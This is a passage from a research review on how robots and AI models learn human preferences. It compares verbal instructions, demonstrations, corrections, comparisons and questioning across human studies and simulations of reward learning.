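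They also made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. An ordinary owner might move the laptop just to get it out of the way, without meaning it as a lesson. They plan to use edits that stop exactly where the movement becomes acceptable, which could show how much extra path length the distance is worth.

### Correcting in words

Saying "Further from the laptop" resolves the same ambiguity by naming the feature, so the robot doesn't have to choose between the laptop, the table edge and the length of the path. Speaking also doesn't tilt the cup. However, the phrase doesn't specify how much further, whereas a push does, at least for the point where the owner lets go.

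Shorter remarks, such as "Stay away!", may not name the feature, in which case the robot has to use the push to interpret the words, as in the driving experiments by Abi Nader and colleagues. The robot also can't turn a remark into a weight if it has no corresponding feature. But an owner who says "laptop" has at least identified what the next feature trace should be about.

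## When do people teach better with words than by showing?

Naming the laptop helps only if the owner knows that the laptop is the problem. An owner may be sure which of two movements is better and still be unable to say why. Experiments in which people teach other people can test how much this matters, because the experimenter can hide the reason from the teacher and see how that affects each channel.

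### Simple and complicated rules

In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played an online game much like the earlier one with coloured shapes and chat messages. The learner had 30 seconds to study a level with five objects in each corner, then eight seconds to collect some of them. Each object added or subtracted one point. The teacher watched and could see which objects added points. After each level, some teachers sent chat messages, and others played the same level themselves while the learner watched. The game had ten levels, and 208 pairs finished them all.

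The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Under the simplest rule, one feature decided whether an object was good, so all triangles might be good. Under the intermediate rule, two features mattered together, so solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones might be good and the rest bad. The hardest rule involved all three features. At the end, learners had to give the value of each kind.

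Learners who read messages knew more than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the rule. Sumers and colleagues scored the three rules at 1, 4 and 6 on a standard scale of logical complexity. In their regression, the coefficients were 0.38 for chat over demonstration, −0.29 for each point of complexity, and 0.11 for the interaction between the two, all clearly significant. These imply that the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the intermediate rule, and 3.6 times for the hardest.

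Demonstration learners also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that only triangles are good. Learners in both groups simplified the hardest rule, but those who watched demonstrations also simplified the intermediate one. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Lack of evidence can't fully explain why demonstrations did worse. If solid pink and hollow blue shapes are good, a learner who sees the teacher collect a solid pink triangle, a solid pink square and a hollow blue triangle can rule out every one-feature rule. Part of the disadvantage therefore probably comes from how people learn from examples, and a program that tracked every possible rule might not have it. Some teachers may also have simplified on purpose, since a rough rule can be good enough for a learner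 with eight seconds to move.

### Teachers who couldn't see the reason

In a second experiment, which 284 pairs finished, Sumers and colleagues dropped the hardest rule and hid the objects' colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. These teachers saw only where the good and bad objects were. Their learners saw the features but not the values.

Hiding the features cut chat learners' odds of a right answer in the final test to about a quarter, relative to any change among demonstration learners. Chat learners still worked out a one-feature rule by the end, but so slowly that they scored fewer points over the ten levels than people who watched demonstrations. With the intermediate rule, both groups did poorly in the final test. Hiding the features therefore removed the advantage of words, but it did not make demonstrations any better at conveying a complicated rule.

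The teacher got the highest possible score in 75% of the demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430), and this share didn't differ significantly between conditions. A teacher who plays well doesn't need to know what the good objects have in common, because the learner can see that they are all triangles.

Teachers who could see the features wrote about colours and shapes. Those who couldn't wrote more but conveyed less, because they had to refer to particular objects. Messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative" don't help in the next level unless the learner remembers what was there. One of these teachers typed out the value of every object in every level, which in principle gives the learner more information than any eight-second demonstration.

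Participants also rated how difficult the game was. With chat and the intermediate rule, teachers and learners agreed that it was easy when the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. With demonstrations, teachers found it easy and learners found it hard in both conditions, since the learner has to work out the rule instead of the teacher.

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had already reported a similar experiment in which values varied in size, from −10 to 10. Circles were good, squares were bad and triangles were worth nothing, and colour showed how good or bad a circle or square was. In the experiment, 164 pairs played ten levels, and another 111 people played alone, some seeing the values directly and others seeing only shapes and colours. The best possible total score was 186.

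| Teaching | Could the teacher see shapes and colours? | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | 100 |
| Chat | No | 59 |
| Demonstration | Yes | 98 |
| Demonstration | No | 105 |
| None, player sees only shapes and colours | – | 59 |
| None, player sees the values | – | 168 |

Messages from a teacher who couldn't see the features helped learners no more than having no teacher. Those teachers resorted to commenting on position and giving single numbers, and their learners rated them the least helpful.

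When teachers could see everything, chat and demonstration learners scored nearly the same but learned different things. The researchers inferred each learner's feature weights from the objects they collected in the last three levels, using a choice model like those in inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstration learners put more weight on circles in general. Only learners whose chat teachers could see the features gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Chat teachers often mentioned that combination straight away, but mentioned the worthless triangles late or never. Demonstrations taught more of the reward than chat did, but less precisely.

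### How close is this to not knowing why?

Of the controlled tests, these experiments come closest to the case of a person who knows what is good but can't say why. In ordinary life, a vague description might mean that the speaker can't find the words or isn't sure what they want. Here the teachers knew the value of every object in front of them and lacked only the features that would explain it. The experimenters knew the true rule, so they could check how much of it the teachers conveyed.

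However, an owner who does not know exactly why they dislike a path can usually see the laptop, the cup and the edge of the table, and can at least guess which of them matters. The hidden-feature teachers could not see the features and had nothing to base a guess on, so the experiments probably exaggerate how poorly words work in practice.

These experiments may also overstate how well demonstrations work. People who can't explain a preference may be unsure of it, in which case their demonstrations would vary too. Steering a character across a screen is easy, so limited skill, which spoils many robot demonstrations, had little effect. The learners could also see all the relevant features on their screens. A robot that lacked the right feature would learn much less from watching until somebody showed it the feature.

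Another artificial restriction was that only the teacher could send messages. A learner who suspected that triangles were good couldn't ask whether particular triangles had been good, though even a teacher who couldn't see the shapes could have answered. Two-way conversation would let them combine the teacher's knowledge of what is good with the learner's view of the features.

### Agents that start without a language

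Words did well in these games partly because both players already knew what "pink" meant. Yu, Goodman and Mu tested whether language has an advantage without shared words by training pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own signals (*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, 2023).

The task resembles the mushroom game. Each object's colour is worth between −6 and 6, and its shape between −3 and 3. The teacher network is given these values, and the student must pick the best of three objects. In the language version, the teacher sends a string of symbols from a vocabulary of 80, which have no meaning at first. In the demonstration version, it shows the student sets of three objects and marks its choice in each. Teacher and student train together on 128,000 games, and the main test uses assignments of values that were not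 used in training.

With four colours and four shapes, students taught with language improved as messages grew to ten symbols, and they ended up ahead of those taught with demonstrations, who stopped improving at about two examples. Five examples can be combined in about a hundred times as many ways as five symbols, so the number of possible signals doesn't explain the difference. Well-chosen examples worked better than random ones.

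Yu and colleagues then varied the number of colours and shapes, with messages of ten symbols or two demonstrations.

| Colours and shapes | Possible assignments of values | Possible sets of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 36 | 84 |
| 4 of each | 576 | 560 |
| 5 of each | 14,400 | 2,300 |
| 6 of each | 518,400 | 7,140 |

Demonstration worked better than language with three of each. With more, demonstration got steadily worse, while language dropped only slightly at six. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful general statements, such as "red is good".

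The result for the simplest task may be due to having too few training examples. The networks trained on 80% of the possible assignments, only about 29 when there are three of each. Language students did as well as demonstration students on those 29 but worse on new ones, so the networks had probably memorised a code that fitted the training games. Harder tasks had many more assignments to learn from. People who already share a language wouldn't need to build one from 29 examples, and in the human experiments chat was no worse than demonstration even for one-feature rules.

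In another test, Yu and colleagues made the teacher less competent by training it on a smaller share of the assignments. Students taught by demonstration did much worse once the share fell to about 20%, and at 5% they did no better than chance. Students taught with language stayed well above chance. But in the one run they examined at 5%, the teacher used only two different messages. Two messages can't describe hundreds of assignments, so each must have stood for something general about which features tend to be good.

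This suggests that a teacher with a poor grasp of the task should use words rather than demonstrations. But the student trained on the same reduced set of games, so we can't tell whether the effect came from the teacher's inexperience or the student's. The teacher also lacked knowledge of the task, which is a different problem from knowing the task well but having an awkward joystick.

### Do people know what they want?

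The human teachers in these games could see their objective on the screen. An owner teaching a machine at home has to identify their own objective by introspection, and psychologists disagree about how well people can do that.

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case that people can't reliably explain their own behaviour in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it, so the explanations are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

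Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the statistical tests were unsuitable and that no evidence could refute the claim as stated, according to an abstract on PhilArchive. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study examines the wrong thing, because position is a cause of the decision, and being unaware of a cause doesn't show that people are mistaken about the process of deciding.

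A program that learned from the shoppers' choices in the stocking study would infer that they value stockings on the right. If it learned from what they said instead, it would infer that position doesn't matter, which is presumably what they would want it to assume when it shops for them. So when people don't know what influences them, their choices can be misleading evidence of what they want, even if their stated wishes are still reliable.

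More recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about their own weights. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

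About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. People were worse at describing how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to estimate the weights from a participant's choices. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so participants weren't just inferring their weights from what they had chosen. The researchers used the choices to calculate the weights they treated as correct, so this result doesn't show that self-reports give a program better evidence than choices do.

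The participants also had an easier task than someone writing instructions on a blank page, who has to think of the attributes too. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose and, immediately after 100 choices, listed the nine attributes and asked for a number for each. Having the list put them in a similar position to the teachers who could see the shapes and colours.

### Written instructions and past choices

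*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared such instructions with choices. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and the agent's decisions could affect their pay. They then made 13 new choices, and the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, to predict them.

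| What the language model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that the model had written from the 13 choices | 73% |

Past choices beat instructions by only three points, but that is half of the six points that instructions added to the baseline. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the less obvious pairs. The test somewhat favoured choices, because the new lotteries were structured like the old ones. These choices are also closer to comparisons than to demonstrations, since the person didn't have to perform anything.

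Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people struggling to put their preferences into words. The last row of the table shows that words can express nearly all the information in people's choices, but not that people were aware of the preferences the model described. They may have failed to describe a preference they were aware of, or may never have noticed the pattern in their choices. People's instructions were also much shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for the model's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own, although it predicted 74% of choices when given Claude's instructions.

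Learning from choices had the largest advantage over learning from instructions when a person's choices were hard to reconcile with a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Someone who just weighs prizes by their probability wouldn't reverse their preference like this, because both chances have been divided by four. For people who showed no such reversals, the two methods did about equally well. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices. This only partly fits the human teaching experiments, where complicated rules favoured words but the teachers had the rule's ingredients in front of them. Showing seems to work better when a preference is complicated and nobody has spelled it out.

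### Asking instead of waiting to be told

People writing instructions may not think of the right things to mention, but a machine could ask them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and the model estimated the probability of each answer. In total, 388 people took part.

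Questioning people recovered more of what they wanted than their own written instructions did in 6 of 10 comparisons by the final estimates, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat instructions in every setting, though the stolen-bread setting had too few participants to rule out chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

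For articles, asking people questions also worked better than having them label examples, and the advantage was significant for open questions. An answer such as "I try to avoid politics" covers many articles at once, while a label covers only one. The lotteries in Ellis and Huang's experiment have no obvious topics, which may be why a few choices did so well there.

Questions can reveal gaps in the rules people write. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant would presumably have corrected the rule if the model had shown them the ".edu" address first. Instructions in this task left the model's predictions slightly worse than if it had known nothing about the person, although that could be chance.

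Questions may also change what people want. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the final judgements of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written instructions. But some participants in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) said their conversation with the system had changed their view. The system asks a person to comment on a few examples of an agent's behaviour, guesses which features the person is using, suggests others, and asks for a response. It then asks about the example that is hardest for it to classify.

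In one study, 21 people taught the system what counts as respectful behaviour when an agent picks apples among other agents' orchards. Between them they used 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only two of them used the same set. In the other study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should act when somebody will be harmed whatever it does.

| What the program learned from | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
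|---|---|---|
| Comments on examples, without the reflective questions | 59% | 53% |
| Comments and reflective questions | 68% | 65% |
| 30 labelled examples from the same person | 59% | 79% |

The scores are accuracy on new cases, adjusted in the apple study for the unequal number of respectful and disrespectful ones. The score in the last row comes from a small neural network, and the others come from the language model GPT-3.5. Reflective questions helped in both studies, although the car result was borderline with so few people (p = 0.05). In the car study, 30 labels worked better still. The conversation involved only four to six examples, so teaching with words took fewer examples, but it didn't convey everything that labels could.

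Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the questions changed a participant's idea of respect, only the program that received their answers would have data reflecting the change. Some of the gain may therefore come from tracking a preference that the questions had altered. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the participant would stand by the new view later, which Blair and colleagues didn't test.

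A model may waste questions on things that don't affect the task, so more recent work trains it to ask better ones. Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, train a model to choose better sequences of questions and to summarise the answers, and report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods. Their study compares ways of asking, so the study by Li and colleagues is the only one of these that directly tests questions against instructions people wrote unaided. Li and colleagues used a model from 2023, and a current one might well ask better questions.

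People don't seem to notice when their instructions fall short. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who wrote about their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether the AI agent should receive their instructions or their past choices. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better option, which is not significantly better than chance. Someone's decision to explain rather than show is therefore weak evidence that words are the better way to convey what they want.

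## Which channel does best when the teacher is simulated?

People often choose badly between explaining and showing, so researchers have to measure which works better. This is slow with human teachers. For *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) collected 350 pieces of feedback from seven people, in sessions of about 45 minutes. A simulated teacher can supply tens of thousands, all based on a known reward function. It can also respond to the same situation through every channel, without fatigue or memory of its last answer affecting the response.

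The drawback is that the researchers have to decide how the simulated teacher demonstrates, corrects and describes. Each channel needs its own procedure, and a channel may do well because its procedure reveals more of the answer.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

The broadest of these comparisons is *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. In six of its ten environments, a simulated body learns to run, walk, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm sweeps an object, and the remaining three are driving tasks. For each environment, the researchers recorded 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from programs at different stages of training, so the behaviour ranged from clumsy to skilled. They generated six kinds of feedback from these recordings.

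| Feedback | What the simulated teacher supplies | What the learner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's true reward | Predicts the score |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, leaving out near ties | Scores the better one higher |
| Demonstration | The best attempt by four trained programs from the same starting point | Scores it above random behaviour |
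| Correction | The same attempt | Scores it above the original segment |
| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar moments | Predicts the average |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two clusters | Scores the better one higher |

Demonstrations and corrections therefore consist of the same movements, and differ only in what the learner treats as the worse option.

The researchers trained a neural network on each kind of feedback to predict reward, then trained a new agent to maximise the predicted reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for the swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the trained programs. For the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

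Most of the learned reward functions for the six bodies correlated highly with the true one, and the exceptions were learned from demonstrations and corrections. But correlation did not always match performance. A simulated humanoid trained from demonstrations performed at a nearly expert level despite a low correlation, while the ant performed poorly despite a high one.

The method for learning from demonstrations probably explains much of this. A learner that only has to score skilled behaviour above random behaviour can use any difference between them. In the coffee example, it might reward smooth movement, because the owner moves the arm smoothly and a random program moves it jerkily. An agent that maximises such a reward may behave much like the demonstrator. But the reward function doesn't distinguish a smooth route over the laptop from a smooth route around it, so it is bad at ranking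 mediocre behaviour. The researchers also attribute the result to the trained programs that supply the demonstrations and corrections, which are not optimal themselves. For one walking body, the four programs' scores ranged from 3,717 to 5,860.

The ranking also depended on the amount of feedback. With less feedback, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This test may have been unfair to descriptions. A person who could give only a few would presumably make them general, but the researchers sampled from the 10,000 small clusters instead of making fewer, larger ones.

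### A description without words

The researchers made the descriptions by grouping up to 500,000 recorded moments into 10,000 clusters. In the coffee example, one description might be that each moment is worth −1.7 when the cup is 6 cm from the laptop, 20 cm above the table, slightly tilted and moving left.

These descriptions give a number taken directly from the true reward, which no owner does. The learner has to predict that same number, whereas a comparison provides at most one bit about the total of up to 50 such numbers. We should therefore expect descriptions of this kind to do well.

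In another respect, the recipe makes language less informative than it really is. "It's bad to be near the laptop" covers every height, tilt and direction at once, while a cluster covers one small region and doesn't identify the feature that makes that region bad. The neural network has to infer that feature from thousands of examples.

When the researchers also added errors to the feedback, descriptions were the most robust, and ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. But the errors in descriptions changed only the value, never the region it applied to. The simulation did not include mistakes like that of the driver who said "coin" instead of "cone", or misunderstandings like that of an owner whose "near" means something different from the robot's. The result therefore shows that roughly accurate values for many small regions are good training data. It is not evidence that people could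 supply them, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

The other channels had artificial errors too. For comparisons, the errors mostly reversed choices between nearly equal options, which the researchers say may underestimate how often people misclick. For demonstrations, they randomly altered the recorded positions and actions but did not rerun the movement to see where a wrong action would have led. Moderate errors sometimes improved the trained agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest the errors made the network rely more on clear differences.

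### Overestimating the teacher

A teacher's errors do more damage when the learner doesn't expect them. Ghosal and colleagues studied this by varying the rationality parameter β. Their simulated teachers gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops on a 10 × 10 grid where each of four tile colours had its own reward.

One learner used a β of 1, another estimated β beforehand from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and a third was given the true β. After five pieces of feedback from a very unreliable teacher, the learner that estimated β had much lower regret than the one that used 1, and did about as well as the one given the true value.

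Overestimating β led to high regret, while underestimating it hardly mattered. The coffee example shows why. As before, person A dislikes crossing the laptop, person B cares only about length, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to the owner being A or B. Suppose the owner is A, who either demonstrates the middle route as intended or demonstrates the short route over the laptop by mistake.

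| β the robot assumes | Belief in A after the middle route | Belief in A after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

A robot with a low β learns slowly from a good demonstration but still favours the right owner. If β is high, one mistaken demonstration makes the robot almost rule out that owner, and it would need several good demonstrations to recover.

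Ghosal and colleagues prove that a higher assumed β makes the robot more confident, and that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. They also claim that if the teacher never errs, the true reward fits the feedback at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model, and the claim isn't true in general. An owner who subtracts 10 points for crossing the laptop would choose the middle route with probability 0.88, compared with 0.84 for A, so the harsher owner's reward fits A's demonstration better than A's own reward does. The advice to guess a low β therefore rests mainly on the simulations, and even there a low guess made the estimated weights less accurate, though it had little effect on regret.

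Estimating β can also help when the teacher's errors don't follow the exponential rule. One simulated demonstrator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to intense moments. The learner's regret, on a scale where 1 is no better than random behaviour, was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with β estimated, and 0.05 when the learner was given the demonstrator's exact faults. Estimating β didn't help with demonstrators that were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. The best value of β varied from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on known rewards was a poor guide to the best value for a new one.

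A fault may also affect only some channels. Someone who misunderstands how the robot moves will demonstrate badly, but can still compare two finished movements correctly.

### Which channel suits an unreliable teacher?

Most studies that vary β give the teacher the same value for every channel. Ghosal and colleagues found that even when β is the same for both, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when β is high.

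Suppose an owner controls the robot arm so badly that the route is almost random. Most of the hundreds of possible routes reveal little about the laptop. If the robot instead offers two routes that differ greatly in closeness to the laptop, even an unreliable owner will pick the better one fairly often. But the robot has to guess which feature to ask about. If the owner cares about one of ten things, nine out of ten such questions are wasted, whereas a careful demonstrator would show which one it is. In a small example Ghosal and colleagues built to explain the effect, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons at a β of about 1.

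This advantage applies to well-chosen comparisons. The program searched for the most informative pair of trajectories, and two random ones would have done worse.

In practice, β probably differs between channels, and assuming a wrong value can lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and only 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed 1 for both chose its questions badly and did much worse as a result. In another, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the robot assumed 10 for all three. It still correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but it treated them as more reliable than they were.

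Ghosal and colleagues conclude that robots shouldn't rely on the popular rule of collecting demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, if people follow the exponential model, a robot that collects demonstrations and then chooses its comparisons learns at least as much as one that does the reverse. The two results are compatible because the theorem is about the order in which a robot uses the two channels, not whether it should use both. Demonstrations come first because the robot can adapt its later questions to what it learned from them. If the demonstrations are nearly random, the robot might do better to skip them.

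The seven human teachers provide a small check on the simulations. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's marker keep sliding if they didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory had spent on each colour.

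Estimating β from a person's feedback on four of the reward functions improved what the learner inferred about the fifth from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose between the two channels (p = 0.0001). These results support estimating β separately for each channel. They don't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating, because the experiment was set up to make them worse at it.

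### The ranking changes with the task and the budget

Baur and colleagues study demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, but not language or corrections. They focus on combining channels but also report how well each does alone. In the table, 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 is random behaviour. The first number in each cell comes from the main experiment and the second from a test with equal budgets.

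| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 / 59 | 80 / 45 | 41 / 62 | 84 / 17 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 / 70 | 95 / 61 | 59 / 65 | 90 / 15 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 / 75 | 47 / 45 | 60 / 59 | 46 / 42 |
| Swinging up a double pendulum | 74 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
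| Lunar Lander | 48 / 48 | 116 / 116 | 57 / 57 | 69 / 69 |

In the main experiment, the learner for each grid received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops or a single demonstration. The demonstration beat the comparisons on two of the three grids. Stops did best on the cliff grid, but their score fell from 84 to 17 when every channel received 64 pieces of feedback. For Lunar Lander, 32 demonstrations did far better than 256 pieces of any other feedback in the main experiment. Agents trained from those demonstrations also outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

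Small differences in this table mean little. The result for demonstrations on the cliff grid dropped from 80 to 45 in the equal-budget test, even though the learner could have more of them. Extra demonstrations can't contain less evidence, so the drop presumably comes from chance and different training settings. Standard errors on that grid were about 10 points in the equal-budget test.

Counting pieces of feedback is also a rough way to equalise the channels, because a demonstration on a grid involves a choice at every step and a comparison involves only one. The budget also doesn't account for the different amounts of time people would need to give each kind of feedback.

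Baur and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the learned rewards, using the distance defined in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Demonstrations gave less accurate rewards than comparisons on all three grids and with both budgets, yet in the main experiment demonstrations trained better agents on two of the grids. The same pattern appeared in the ten environments, although Baur and colleagues don't use random behaviour as the alternative to a demonstration. Their maps of the learned rewards suggest a reason. After demonstrations, uncertainty about the reward is low along the demonstrated route and high almost everywhere else. Comparisons cover more of the grid but sometimes give a high reward to places that trajectories merely pass through often. Ratings identify the goal, and stops identify the places to avoid.

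Demonstration scores also fell most when the learner overestimated the teacher. When the learner took an almost random demonstrator to be careful, the score fell from 80 to 15 on the cliff grid and from 95 to 10 on the sparse one. When the learner overestimated a comparison judge's β by an even larger factor, the scores fell from 59 to 47 and from 80 to 20, respectively. The learner had only one demonstration, so it had no other evidence to offset a bad one. On the trap grid, where demonstrations had already done poorly, their score fell only from 47 to 43.

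### When the program chooses the channel

Different channels may be useful at different times, but comparisons that give each channel a fixed budget can't show this. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a rating of good or bad. Before each question, the program calculates how much every possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the weights, averaged over the possible answers, and asks the one with the largest average reduction.

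They tested it on four problems, each with 20 questions. In three of them (controlling a simple moving system, landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza), the program asked for one demonstration and then almost always for comparisons, though it sometimes went back to demonstrations in the landing task. In the fourth, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and for comparisons after that.

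The fourth problem was unusual because the learner had to estimate eight weights directly. Each "trajectory" was a list of eight weights, which scored higher the closer it was to the true list. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded demonstrations because a demonstration would have nearly revealed the answer. A correction reveals part of the answer, since it replaces the robot's list with a better one, so the success of corrections here is weak evidence of how well they work when a person pushes a robot's arm.

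In these tests, described in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), the simulated teacher gave a demonstration by generating a batch of random trajectories and returning the best. For a correction, it considered only trajectories at least as good as the robot's and returned the one with the most improvement for the least change. A trajectory counted as "good" if it was in the top quarter of a random batch.

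The learner interpreted these answers with a β of 20 for every channel. It treated a demonstration as better than every trajectory in its own random batch, but a correction as better only than the trajectory it replaced. A demonstration therefore ruled out far more rewards than a correction did. The learner also ignored that the teacher had made the smallest worthwhile change, which could have shown which parts of the original trajectory were already acceptable.

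On average, choosing among channels worked better than using any single one. The advantage was most consistent when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting point, because a second demonstration from there is likely to repeat the first. In the geometric analysis by Larian and colleagues, demonstrations were also most useful early on.

Fitzgerald and colleagues then gave each type of answer an effort score: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. With these scores, the program selected verdicts more often. It divided the expected information by the logarithm of the score, so a demonstration needed to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a verdict to be worth choosing, even though its score was four times as high. Dividing by the score itself would presumably have led to even fewer demonstrations. The scores were only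 examples, and nobody had measured how much effort the answers would take.

The ranking can also change with the form of the reward function. Callaghan tried three forms in further simulations and found that the form affected how often the program chose each channel. The program usually learned best when its reward function had the same form as the teacher's.

More feedback can make a learner worse if it lacks a relevant feature. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, each of 500 simulated teachers gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. One learner lacked a relevant feature and performed worse with more comparisons, because it attributed the answers to the two features it had.

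### Sentences that have to be interpreted

None of the simulated teachers so far produces sentences. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compares real instructions with demonstrations and choices between trajectories. The robot moves through a simulated house, either to find an object or to get as far as possible from where it started. A user may want it to hurry, explore thoroughly or avoid bumping into things at night.

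The researchers first trained one policy that accepts any set of weights on such objectives. Setting all the weight on time makes the robot hurry, while weights of 0.3 on exploration and 0.7 on safety suit a house with a sleeping child. To personalise the robot, a program only has to find the user's weights, of which there are at most five. It can do this in three ways:

- From a demonstration, it finds the weights under which the trained policy would be most likely to take the same actions.
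- From comparisons, it finds the weights that best explain the user's choices under the exponential rule.
- From an instruction, ChatGPT proposes the weights after reading definitions of the objectives and six examples written by experts.

Comparisons performed best, and they worked even better when users compared two groups of trajectories, each group produced by one set of weights, instead of two single trajectories. In tests with people, group comparisons were 17.8% more effective than ordinary ones, probably because groups make differences in style easier to see.

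The method for demonstrations assumes that the user moves like the trained policy. If a person looks around a room in a way the policy never would, the program still has to explain those actions as some mixture of hurry, exploration and safety. Language has an easier task here than in the coffee example, because the objectives are already listed and the model only has to weight them. But "Be quiet, the baby is asleep" doesn't specify whether safety should get 0.7 or 0.9, whereas a user can keep answering comparisons until the program has settled on a weight. The language model is also from 2023, and a current one might choose better weights.

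### Where the simulations agree

None of the studies that compare several tasks finds one channel best in all of them. In studies that report both the accuracy of the learned reward and the behaviour it produces, demonstrations look better when judged by behaviour than by accuracy. Demonstrations tend to be a good way to start if the teacher is competent, and comparisons tend to be a good way to continue if the program can choose which comparisons to ask for.

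In the ten environments, learners needed fewer comparisons than most other kinds of feedback, which seems to contradict the last point. But that study counts each demonstration as a single comparison with random behaviour. The other studies treat a demonstration as a choice among many trajectories or as a series of choices between actions, so it provides far more information.

The recipes also explain why the studies disagree about noisy demonstrations.

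| Study | What a demonstration is | What happens when it goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | The best attempt by four trained programs | Recorded positions and actions change slightly at random | Accuracy is low but falls little |
| Ghosal and colleagues | A series of choices that follow the exponential rule | Worse actions become more likely | Comparisons become more informative |
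| Baur and colleagues | A series of choices that follow the exponential rule | The demonstrator acts almost at random, unknown to the learner | Scores collapse on two of three grids |
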